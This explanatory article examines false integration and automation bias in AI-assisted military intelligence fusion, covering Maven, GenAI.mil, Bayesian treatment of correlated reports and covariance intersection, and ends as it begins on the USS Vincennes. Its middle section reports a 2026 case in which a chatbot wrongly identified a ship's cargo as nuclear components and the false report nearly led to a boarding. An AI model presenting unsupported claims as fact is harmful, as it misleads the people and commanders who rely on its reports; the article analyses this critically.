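# False integration and automation bias in AI-assisted military warning and intelligence fusion

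## Warning, intelligence fusion and the two errors

Warning is intelligence that an attack or other hostile act may be coming, delivered to leaders in time for them to respond. Producing it requires intelligence fusion, which combines reports from different sources and sensors into one picture or assessment. People used to do nearly all of this work, but armed forces now give a growing share of it to software, including language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

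Two errors can follow. The first is false integration, in which the software merges separate, ambiguous reports into one account that the reports, taken together, do not support. The second is automation bias, in which the people who receive the account follow it despite contrary information they have, or fail to look for what it leaves out.

### How a warning is made

The work starts with collection. Satellites photograph bases and ports, antennas pick up radio and telephone traffic (signals intelligence), agents and diplomats report what they hear, and newspapers and social media add much more. Most of this material has nothing to do with an attack.

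Analysts sort intelligence using indicators, which are observable events, such as troop movements, that they treat as evidence of an adversary's preparations. An army can hardly invade without first taking steps such as bringing fuel forward, cancelling leave or setting up field hospitals, so analysts can list these steps in peacetime and watch for them. But armies also take most of these steps for exercises, and sometimes just to intimidate.

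Next, an all-source analyst compares the photographs, intercepts and agents' reports and looks for an explanation that fits them all. The analyst then writes a finished report, which gives a judgement in prose, usually with some statement of confidence. A commander or minister reads the finished report but seldom the material behind it. If the analyst has wrongly connected two reports, nothing in the finished text distinguishes that mistake from the other statements.

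Strategic warning aims to give policymakers as long as possible to prepare a response, whether through deterrence, diplomacy or military measures, according to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, an American think tank) and the UK's Alan Turing Institute.

Leaders can also use that time badly. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, Dennis Phua uses the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 as an example. Taiwan reported the aircraft and ships as they came, but their purpose was unclear because political signalling, coercion, deterrence and preparation for war were all plausible. Phua argues that governments often need less confidence to respond to events than to interpret them. A leader can move ships on a warning that nobody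 has yet understood, and the other side can see the ships move. Phua offers no measurements, but his argument explains how a mistaken warning can do harm before anyone fires a shot.

### Three jobs under one name

The word "fusion" covers three quite different jobs, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest and most mechanical kind of fusion is merging sensor tracks. A track is a record of one object's position over time. If a radar and an infrared camera each hold a track, software works out whether both belong to the same aircraft and, if so, combines them into a better estimate than either gives alone. The characteristic mistake is an association error, which means attaching a report or sensor reading to the wrong person, ship, aircraft or event. An aircraft cannot be in two places at once, so a wrong match between tracks will often become apparent after a few more radar sweeps.

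Links between records are harder to check. A name in a port log, a telephone number in an intercept and an entry in a company register may refer to one man or to three. Software compares spellings, dates and addresses and joins the records that match well enough. No later radar sweep will correct a wrong match, so two men who share a name can remain merged in a database for years.

Another task is to combine many reports into a single assessment, a few paragraphs on what an adversary is doing and perhaps why. Until recently only people could do this. Language models can now draft an assessment very quickly, and the draft may well contain claims about intentions, which no sensor measures.

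Commercial products combine these jobs. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed a largely American sample of military decision-support systems. They found vendors advertising tools that map forces and also plan operations or predict outcomes. They list early warning of preparations for war among the uses that government and industry leaders have proposed. They advise extra scrutiny for any system that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile. They also cite research showing that few military models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. By that standard, the merged radar track has fairly strong support and the written assessment has the weakest. An officer who sees both on one screen may have no easy way to recognize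 this difference.

### False integration

"False integration" is a working label here and not an established term. An invented example shows what it refers to. Over two days, three reports reach an analyst who watches an unfriendly country across a strait:

1. A satellite photograph shows forty fuel trucks at the base of that country's 4th Brigade, near the coast.
2. In an intercepted telephone call, an officer tells his wife that his leave is off. He does not name his unit.
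3. A source at the port says that two civilian ferries have stopped running. He has heard that the navy wants them.

A program merges them: "The 4th Brigade has cancelled leave and fuelled its vehicles, and the navy has requisitioned ferries to carry it across the strait this week."

Most of the words in that sentence come from reports, but the connections between them do not. Nobody had connected the officer to the 4th Brigade. The source at the port was repeating a rumour, which the merged sentence states as fact. No report mentions a crossing, and "this week" has no source. Perhaps the brigade exercises every spring, the officer has annoyed his colonel and the ferries need new engines. The merged sentence excludes ordinary, unrelated explanations like these.

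Three possible indicators in two days are still a good reason to photograph the port again and find out which unit the officer belongs to. Joining weak reports is legitimate, and it is often the only way to detect anything. A careful analyst would write that the three might be connected and name the evidence that would settle it. The error is to go from "might be connected" to "are connected" without that evidence. People made this error long before they had computers, but software can make it faster and more often, and a language model will put the result in clean prose.

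### Automation bias, and why the errors compound

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it, or to miss what the system does not flag. Psychologists have produced both errors in experiments.

Suppose the sentence about the 4th Brigade reaches an officer on night watch. A calendar on her desk shows that the brigade holds a fuel exercise in this week every year, but she recommends putting the fleet to sea anyway. She has acted on a wrong recommendation, which is an error of commission. Suppose instead that the program had also received a fourth report, that the country's landing craft were all in dry dock, and had ranked it too low to display. The officer was free to search further, but nothing on the screen prompted her to, and she did not. This is an error of omission, which is harder to notice afterwards because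 there is no bad decision to point to.

The two errors compound because human review is supposed to catch false integration, and automation bias weakens human review. As a hypothetical example, suppose an office produces 1,000 merged assessments, of which 20 are false. Reviewers who catch 90% of the false ones let 2 through. If trust in the machine lowers their catch rate to 50%, they let 10 through. If the software also allows the office to produce 10,000 assessments, 100 false ones get through at the same rates. Each reviewer would then have a tenth of the time for each assessment, so the catch rate would probably fall below 50%.

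The number of false assessments that reach a commander is the number produced, times the share that are false, times the share of false ones that reviewers miss. Automation can raise both the number produced and the share missed, so a system that makes fewer mistakes per assessment than a human analyst can still deliver more false assessments.

The two errors are linked. A reviewer usually spots a bad merge by noticing something that does not fit, such as an officer with no unit or the word "heard". Merging tends to remove those details, so the text that most needs checking contains the fewest clues that something is wrong. The danger is real. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN reporting that a flawed intelligence report prepared with the help of AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026.

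### The case for automated fusion

Fusion by hand is not safe either, because there is far too much to read. US defence officials have acknowledged that they collect data faster than they can turn it into usable intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of a conference report. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency added that valuable material sits in disconnected systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials as saying that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main fusion platform, processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would each need a full eight-hour shift to read that much. Much of it is surely routine or duplicated, but a person or a system still has to work out which parts.

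People can die when nobody connects separate reports. The standard example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The national commission that investigated them found that American agencies had held separate pieces of information about the plotters and had not pooled them. Balakrishnan and colleagues open with the same attacks and describe how analysts working by hand misread data, misjudge its credibility, or leave out relevant data, often because they do not know that a source exists. Software has a clear advantage on the last problem, because a program with access to two agencies' databases can match a name across both without anyone knowing whom to call. Getting that access depends more on law and bureaucracy than on computing.

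Balakrishnan and colleagues expect AI to help mostly in two ways. It would track indicators of conflict more accurately by using more data, and it would quickly lay out possible outcomes after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services normally neglect. They envision round-the-clock monitoring of Chinese or Russian troop activity, and argue that even a slightly earlier alert can determine whether a government acts or only reacts. They even say that good coverage of conflict indicators will be impossible without AI.

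They give little evidence for their hopes. They cite as successes the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine accurately, and the US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. For both, they rely on press accounts and give no false alarm rate. This makes the successes hard to judge, because a system that predicts an attack every week will also predict the real one.

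They concede that in April 2025 they found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They expect analysts to use outputs as one more source of data, not as finished intelligence. They also warn that the more datasets engineers integrate, the harder it becomes to trace a conclusion back to its origins, which nearly describes how false integration escapes notice. One academic they interviewed thought that early-stage models need not be accurate, so long as they provoke thought. That would be a good way to use them if analysts could be relied on to treat the output only as a prompt for thought, but automation bias is the reason to doubt that they would.

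They also report that government interviewees suggested testing such models by supplying the information analysts had before Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks and checking whether the model would have foreseen the attacks. This test is sensible for a purpose-built statistical model but works poorly for a language model whose training text already includes histories of both events.

The case looks strongest for search and linking, where the machine finds a report no one knew about and a person can then read it. It is much weaker for the final written judgement.

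### What is in use in 2026

Maven began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the software company Palantir has since built it into a platform that takes in data from over 150 sources, by the company's own account, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary signed a memo to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable line in the budget. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. That saves a great deal of switching between screens, but it may also remove places where a discrepancy would have shown up.

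Use of Maven has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that by late September a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000. An agreement of 1 October opened the system to every Marine Corps command, Terrill reports, and the Marines had already replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application. Much of the best-known use is targeting. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. This is a claim about capacity, not a record of what officers approved, but it suggests the pace that any human check would have to match.

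GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 and counted a million unique users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). By September it offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that a senior official said that month that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost daily. The headline of an article published a day later, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), conflicts with that total, since a single week cannot have more users than the whole period. The platform is very widely used on either figure, but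 neither shows how many people use it to merge intelligence. The Pentagon introduced it on an unclassified network for back-office work and similar tasks. Officials plan to put the same models on the secret and top-secret networks, where the intelligence reports are.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out the policy behind both systems in an AI strategy issued on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven projects. One is GenAI.mil, for use "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the strike. A third, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

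Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." His measures of success include speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and mission impact. He names no measure of how often the output is wrong, although mission impact could be defined to include one. Probasco and colleagues had recommended that militaries confine language models to a defined set of tasks and test them carefully on those tasks under different operational conditions. A 30-day deadline for each new model leaves little time for such testing.

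## The false report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the claim was wrong and had come from a chatbot. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The events resemble the invented example of the 4th Brigade, except that here aircraft took off.

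### How good the evidence is

CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the number of sources differs from one detail to another. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a long passage of CNN's article, so most of the claims can be sorted by sourcing. The last row comes from Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account that follows CNN's text closely.

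| Detail | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Such tools had produced similar errors before | One source |

Retellings have blurred these differences. Ynetnews attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Some outlets have also exaggerated the story. CNN described a plan to intercept and board the ship, but Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described an attack. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* changed the "components" to "nuclear arms on board", and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*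 says the episode almost started World War III. "Almost started a war" is one person's estimate of how China would have reacted, though a boarding could certainly have gone badly.

All these accounts are based on the CNN article, so they amount to one report. The account of what the analyst and the chatbot did matters most here, but it is also the hardest part to assess. Neither Știrile ProTV nor Tiền Phong's *Hé lộ sự cố Mỹ suýt tấn công tàu Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese account that follows CNN similarly closely, gives the number of sources for it. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

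The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times. No official confirmation, denial or correction appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether Congress or an inspector general has opened an inquiry. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi, an academic at Fudan University, on the danger of putting speed before verification. His comments are not a government reply.

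Four people agree about the interception plan, which is reasonable support for a news story of this kind. The account below treats CNN's outline as probably right and the details as less certain.

### The manifest and the chatbot

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about "some intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest", or cargo list. That reporting had originated with Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. It may have come from someone who had read and summarized the manifest, or who had only heard about it, so some detail may have been lost before any AI was involved.

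Accounts differ on where the analyst worked. CNN mentions only "a special operations command analyst", while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at the Pacific command. The location affects who could have caught the mistake. An analyst in Hawaii could probably have found the people who obtained the information and asked them what it contained, whereas an analyst elsewhere was working from text that had already passed from one headquarters to another.

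The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and misidentified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components. Nobody has published the inputs, but an invented case shows how such a mistake could happen. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and cheese-packing factories use. Suppose also that a trade website listed a buyer whose name resembled that of a sanctioned company, and that in an intercepted call a shipping agent sounded nervous about a delivery. A chatbot could combine these details and wrongly conclude that the pumps were for a nuclear weapons program, even though each detail came from a real source.

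If something like this happened, the episode was a case of false integration. But CNN's account also fits a simpler mistake, such as a misread product name in one line of the manifest.

Many outlets call the error a hallucination, the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a language model. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot made up its conclusion, and Feng quotes the technology site Ars Technica on "a hallucinating AI". CNN seems to have used the word when relaying one source's remark that the episode was not isolated, but in the passage that Slashdot quotes, the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". The choice of word affects what a reviewer should look for. A reviewer can expose an invented document by searching for it and not finding it. But if the model wrongly connected real documents, the search will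 find them all and may reassure the reviewer. To catch that error, someone has to read the documents and check whether they are about the same cargo.

However it happened, the chatbot's answer combined material from a public website with material from secret intercepts. Unless the answer distinguished between them, a reader could not tell which part came from which source, or whether either was relevant to the cargo. The intercepts also made the claim sound somewhat better founded than if it had been based on a web search alone.

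The analyst was in the best position to notice the error, because they had both the reporting on the manifest and the chatbot's answer, and could have looked for the line that identified the cargo. The Maritime Executive states that the analyst did not detect the error, while TechRadar treats it as unclear whether the analyst knew. An honest mistake is more likely, because it would be odd to send out a report that one knew to be false.

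The use of signals intelligence suggests that the tool ran on a government system. Public chatbots have no access to classified databases, so the analyst would otherwise have had to paste secret material into an outside service, which would have been a serious security breach. The New Republic mentions GenAI.mil as a possibility, but that portal began on an unclassified network and so would be poorly suited to handling secret intercepts. A government system would not necessarily have been more accurate. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

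### The standard report format

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Știrile ProTV and Tiền Phong both describe this as a type of document that military officials trust. This second use of AI may have contributed as much as the original mistake to the launch of aircraft.

Anyone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a machine wrote it, but the finished report apparently did not make the use of AI clear, since officials discovered it only when they examined the report closely just before the operation. Either the report carried no label or its readers overlooked it. The report's provenance, the record of where each claim came from and how it was processed, had been lost.

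The report format made the claim look more authoritative. Officers receive too many reports to investigate each one, so they use a report's appearance as a rough guide to how much work went into it. The headings, markings and flat official prose suggest that a trained person has weighed the sources, and perhaps that a colleague has read the result. This used to be a fair inference, because writing such a document by hand involved much of the work of checking it. Someone who has to write out what a source reported will usually look at the source again. Software can fill in the same template in seconds, whether or not anyone has looked at the sources. The format is then much weaker evidence that a report was checked, but readers who learned to trust it earlier have no reason to notice the change.

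Hindustan Times reports that military officials treated the document as regular intelligence. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, Schuler (2026) writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. That caution is justified because no recipient has publicly explained why they believed it.

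Rewriting may also have removed expressions of doubt. A chatbot's answer might say that a material "could be consistent with" nuclear use, and a second pass through the software could turn this into a statement that the ship is carrying nuclear components. It is not known whether this happened.

A supervisor or second reader could have stopped the report before it went out. TechRadar notes that it is not known which checks, if any, the report went through. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different instructions, with no single standard for verifying their output. Schuler points out that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable. A traceable report would have shown its readers that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot, but the principle evidently did not ensure this in practice.

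Some older intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, also told CNN that the technology had pushed analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster, according to Știrile ProTV. Several sources added that young analysts in particular trust the tools too readily. Experienced people in most professions make similar complaints about younger colleagues, and none of the accounts gives this analyst's age. The complaint about pace is more convincing because it fits the Pentagon's own emphasis on speed. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," but it is unclear whether a person working alone would have reached the same bad idea more slowly.

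### The boarding party

Lillis and Cohen write that the report "immediately set off alarm bells". Officers made plans to intercept the ship, armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.

By now the people planning the operation had a finished document, but the chatbot's answer and the manifest reporting behind its claim were elsewhere, and the analyst probably was too. The preparations could also make the claim look stronger. An officer who sees other headquarters drawing up plans may well assume that somebody there has checked the intelligence, and the officers there may assume the same about him. No account describes what the participants thought, so this explanation of how the claim got past so many readers is a guess.

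Quite a few people could still have caught the error. Any recipient could have asked for the underlying reporting. A specialist in nuclear technology might have asked exactly what the material was and what else it is used for. The staff in Hawaii who had handled the reporting on the manifest could have compared that reporting with the new report, if it reached them.

The commanders had some good reasons to move quickly. The ship could keep moving while analysts conferred, and a shipment of nuclear components would have been serious because the United States was at war with Iran partly over nuclear weapons. The war probably also made the claim seem plausible, although The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. By Phua's argument, it made sense to ready a boarding party while someone checked the report. But in CNN's account, officials examined the report closely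 only when the operation was about to begin, and they could have done so when they started planning it.

### The late check

The operation stopped because officials "dug deeper" into the report, as CNN put it. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

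Nobody has said publicly who these officials were or what prompted them to look, so it is hard to know how reassured to be. The United States was lucky if one officer had a hunch, but if a routine check before every boarding caught the error, the system has a working safeguard, although it comes late.

It is also unclear which of the two discoveries mattered more. According to Engadget, the military was close to seizing the ship until officials learned that the claim was AI-generated. AI generation is a good reason to doubt a report, but it does not show that the report is wrong, and it will become less useful as a warning sign once most reports involve some AI. Comparing the claim about the cargo with the reporting on the manifest tests the claim itself, and works whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

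One person asked the question and sent out the false report, and others read it, planned the interception and prepared to board. Defenders of military AI often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve before the output leads to action, as a safeguard against bad output. Officials did catch the error in time, and The Maritime Executive concludes that the episode was therefore merely "a misuse of resources". That is a fair description of the outcome, but the review came after forces had moved, when there was little time to correct another mistake. Hindustan Times reports that a source familiar with military policy told CNN there is "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

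This report probably received a second look because it was about to send armed Americans onto a Chinese ship. Most intelligence reports have less dramatic consequences, and an equally false one about an ordinary cargo might go into a database, where another analyst or chatbot could later find it and treat it as fact. TechRadar reports that GenAI.mil alone received tens of millions of prompts within five months. Many of these surely concerned office work, and the error rate among the rest cannot be estimated from a single known near miss.

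## How combining reports produces confidence the evidence does not support

A judgment that an attack is "likely" is the result of a calculation, even if nobody did it on paper. An analyst or a program started with an estimate of how probable an attack was, then raised or lowered it as reports came in. The correct way to do this, Bayes' theorem, has been known since the eighteenth century. Under the theorem, the same three reports can justify a confidence of 56%, 20% or 5%, depending on where they came from and what they refer to, but merging reports tends to remove that information.

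### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is easiest with odds, which set the probability that something is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

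Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a medical example. At a clinic, 1 patient is sick for every 4 who are healthy, and a test turns black three times as often for the sick as for the healthy. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives 3:4, so 3 of every 7 patients whose test turns black are sick (43%).

Jack Zlotnick worked on the rule as a CIA analyst and later applied it to warning in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Suppose foreign troops deploy to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of war double. The analyst only has to assume each possibility in turn and judge how well the report fits it, without arguing that war is or isn't imminent. A report that fits both equally well has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it sounds.

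### Three reports and three answers

Suppose an attack has followed 1% of past troop movements like those now visible near a border. Three reports arrive about the moving brigade. A friendly intelligence service reports that the brigade is loading tanks onto trains, an embassy reports that its officers' leave has been cancelled, and a newspaper reports that it has set up a field hospital. Each report is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not.

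| What lies behind the reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Revised odds | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent pieces of evidence | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| The field hospital belongs to another unit, on a routine exercise | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| One railway clerk told all three sources the story | 5 | 5 to 99 | 5% |

A reader who sees only "the brigade is loading tanks, has cancelled leave and has set up a field hospital" cannot tell which row applies. The clerk is especially hard to identify as the common origin because each source passed on a different part of his story, so the reports look like three separate findings that agree.

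Reports from three separate witnesses must also be conditionally independent, which means that once you know whether an attack is coming, one report makes the others neither more nor less likely. Reports of military preparations often fail this test. Suppose the brigade always takes all three steps before an attack, but also takes all three in every exercise, and it exercises one week in five. The first report an analyst receives has a likelihood ratio of 5, whichever step it describes. The other two add nothing, because the brigade takes all three steps whether it is preparing for an attack or an exercise. The probability of attack is therefore still 5% after all three reports, even though they are accurate and describe different events.

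Zlotnick describes a similar problem late in a crisis. A large country has threatened a small neighbour for weeks with shrill propaganda and military alerts. By the time its troops move to the border, the only believable alternative to invasion is heavy pressure just short of it. Troop movements fit that almost as well, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. After an invasion the same movements look like an obvious sign, which is one reason inquiries so easily blame analysts.

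### Circular reporting and partial dependence

The railway clerk is a case of circular reporting, in which one source reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst mistakes it for several sources. This can happen by accident, when agencies share material without saying where it came from, or a deceiver can arrange it. Writers on intelligence often cite as an example the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which appeared in the American estimate of 2002. The many press accounts of the Chinese ship, all based on CNN's, have the same structure.

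The CIA encountered this problem when it applied Bayes' rule to past crises. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a 1967 test in which analysts reassessed the evidence that the Soviet Union would put strategic missiles in Cuba. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles on the island, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. Suppose an analyst had given each report a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which treats it as nearly worthless evidence. Multiplying 200 of those ratios gives about 190 million, enough to make the analyst all but certain of missiles.

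The CIA addressed this by counting events instead of reports. Ten reports of one event can make an analyst surer that it happened, but they don't make the event stronger evidence of an attack. If tanks are five times as likely to be loaded before an attack as otherwise, a thousand photographs of the same tanks can raise a 1% prior to about 5% at most. The analysts also combined related items, such as successive photographs of one missile site or broadcasts on one propaganda theme. Zlotnick wanted to keep the refugee reports, because a hundred of them should count for more than one. He suggested asking how much more likely such unconfirmed stories were to appear if the missiles were coming than if they were not.

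Counting this way leaves very little evidence. The analysts set the odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against missiles. Eight months of what Zlotnick calls massive collection lowered them only to 3 to 1 by mid-September, and new evidence made them even by the end of the first week of October. American aircraft photographed the missiles a week later. The people who chose the likelihood ratios in 1967 knew the missiles had been found, so the result shows little about how well the method would have worked at the time. But it does illustrate how much the answer depends on the starting odds when there are few separate pieces of evidence.

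Most real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. The correct figure for a second report is then its conditional likelihood ratio, which takes the first report as already known:

P(second report, given an attack and the first report) ÷ P(second report, given no attack and the first report)

Suppose an agency that looks for itself will report preparations 50% of the time before an attack and 10% of the time otherwise, which gives the ratio of 5. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the second agency repeats the first agency's report without looking for itself. Once the first agency has reported preparations, the second will report them too 55% of the time before an attack (10% from copying, plus half of the remaining 90%) and 19% of the time when no attack is coming. The ratio falls from 5 to 2.9. If the chance of copying is 50%, the ratio falls to 1.4.

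If two later agencies each copy the first one 10% of the time, three matching reports justify a confidence of 30%, instead of the 56% they would justify if they were independent. If the agencies copy half the time, the figure is 9%. Agreement between independent agencies is strong evidence because they seldom make the same false report. Even a little copying makes shared false reports much more likely, so agreement justifies much less confidence.

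People who combine evidence intuitively may instead be underconfident. Zlotnick reports experiments at the University of Michigan in which people read a series of events, judged the likelihood ratio of each, and gave their own final odds. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically said 2 to 1. This is a reason to let a machine multiply the ratios. But the calculation has to account for overlap between reports, and a person's tendency to underreact happens to offset some of the error from counting one source three times.

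### Why most alarms are false

The 1% starting figure affects the answer as much as the reports do. Suppose a warning system detects 90% of coming attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks. If an attack is coming in 100 out of 10,000 weeks, the system will sound in 90 of those weeks and in 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, will be correct.

A 1% chance of attack each week implies an attack about every two years, far more often than most borders are attacked. If attacks come about once in twenty years, the weekly chance is roughly 0.1%, and fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are correct. The evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 999 to raise that 0.1% chance to 50%.

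The rarity of attacks also makes a warning system hard to test. Zlotnick observes that the situation usually stays the same from one week to the next, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will nearly always be right but will miss the weeks that matter. A test on current events would therefore need many trials to yield a few useful ones.

A warning system can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. An alarm that is right 15% of the time easily justifies another satellite pass, and perhaps some quiet precautions. But it becomes misleading when someone passes it on as a finding that an attack is coming. "The system detects 90% of attacks" sounds like "this alarm is 90% likely to be right", but in the example above the alarm is only 15% likely to be right.

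### The same mistake in sensor fusion

Engineers who merge sensor tracks have studied this problem for decades and have a partial solution for numerical estimates. Each sensor gives an estimate and a variance, which is the average squared error to expect from it. Suppose two coastal stations both put a ship 10 km from a harbour, each with a variance of 1 square kilometre. If their errors are independent, software can average the estimates and correctly state a variance of 0.5. If one station had just passed on the other's reading, the variance would still be 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), a paper on combining robots' estimates, uses the same figures and points out that halving the variance is unjustified if the two estimates are copies of the same error.

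Between these extremes, the true variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Software that assumes ρ is zero will calculate a variance of 0.5 whatever the actual correlation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists ordinary ways for errors to become correlated, such as two sensors relying on the same map, or one data stream already containing measurements from the other.

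Networks can make this much worse. Suppose one station sends its estimate of a ship's position to another, which sends it straight back, and the first station treats the reply as new evidence. The stated variance halves with each round trip. After ten, the typical error the first station reports has fallen from 1 km to about 31 metres, although nobody has taken another measurement.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a remedy in 1997 called covariance intersection. For two estimates a and b with variances A and B, it gives a merged estimate x with variance P:

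P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

x = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

The weight ω can be any number between 0 and 1. When a position has several coordinates, A, B and P are covariance matrices, which also record how errors in different directions are correlated. Ordinary fusion for independent estimates adds A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in full, whereas this method multiplies them by weights that sum to 1. For the ship, both variances are 1, so P⁻¹ = ω + (1 − ω) = 1. The merged variance is therefore 1 whichever weight the engineer chooses, and the software reports no unjustified gain in precision.

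The method gives up some precision to provide this guarantee. *State Estimation* (2026) criticizes it as pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use whatever independent information the sources contain. When the sources estimate a single number, the combined estimate is never more precise than the better of the two. The method is more useful when sensors have different strengths, such as a radar that measures distance well and a camera that measures direction well.

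An analyst can apply the same caution to likelihood ratios by raising each ratio to a power, with the powers summing to one, and multiplying the results. Three reports that each have a ratio of 5 then give a combined ratio of 5 instead of 125, and the probability of attack stays at 5% instead of rising to 56%. An analyst who does not know where the reports came from can use 5% as the cautious estimate and accept 56% only with evidence that the reports are independent.

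Engineers also have the advantage that they can often check their error estimates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends comparing actual errors with stated ones throughout a system's use. If the stated variance for a single coordinate is accurate, the squared error divided by that variance will average about 1. For the copied ship reading it would average 2, which would prompt engineers to look for the shared data. A radar supplies thousands of such comparisons in a day. An office that issues written assessments may wait months to learn whether one was right, and sometimes it never learns.

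### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Covariance intersection assumes that both estimates describe the same object, so it does not protect against association errors. Such errors were involved when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the Airbus, on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They had about seven minutes between detecting it and deciding to fire, while also fighting Iranian gunboats.

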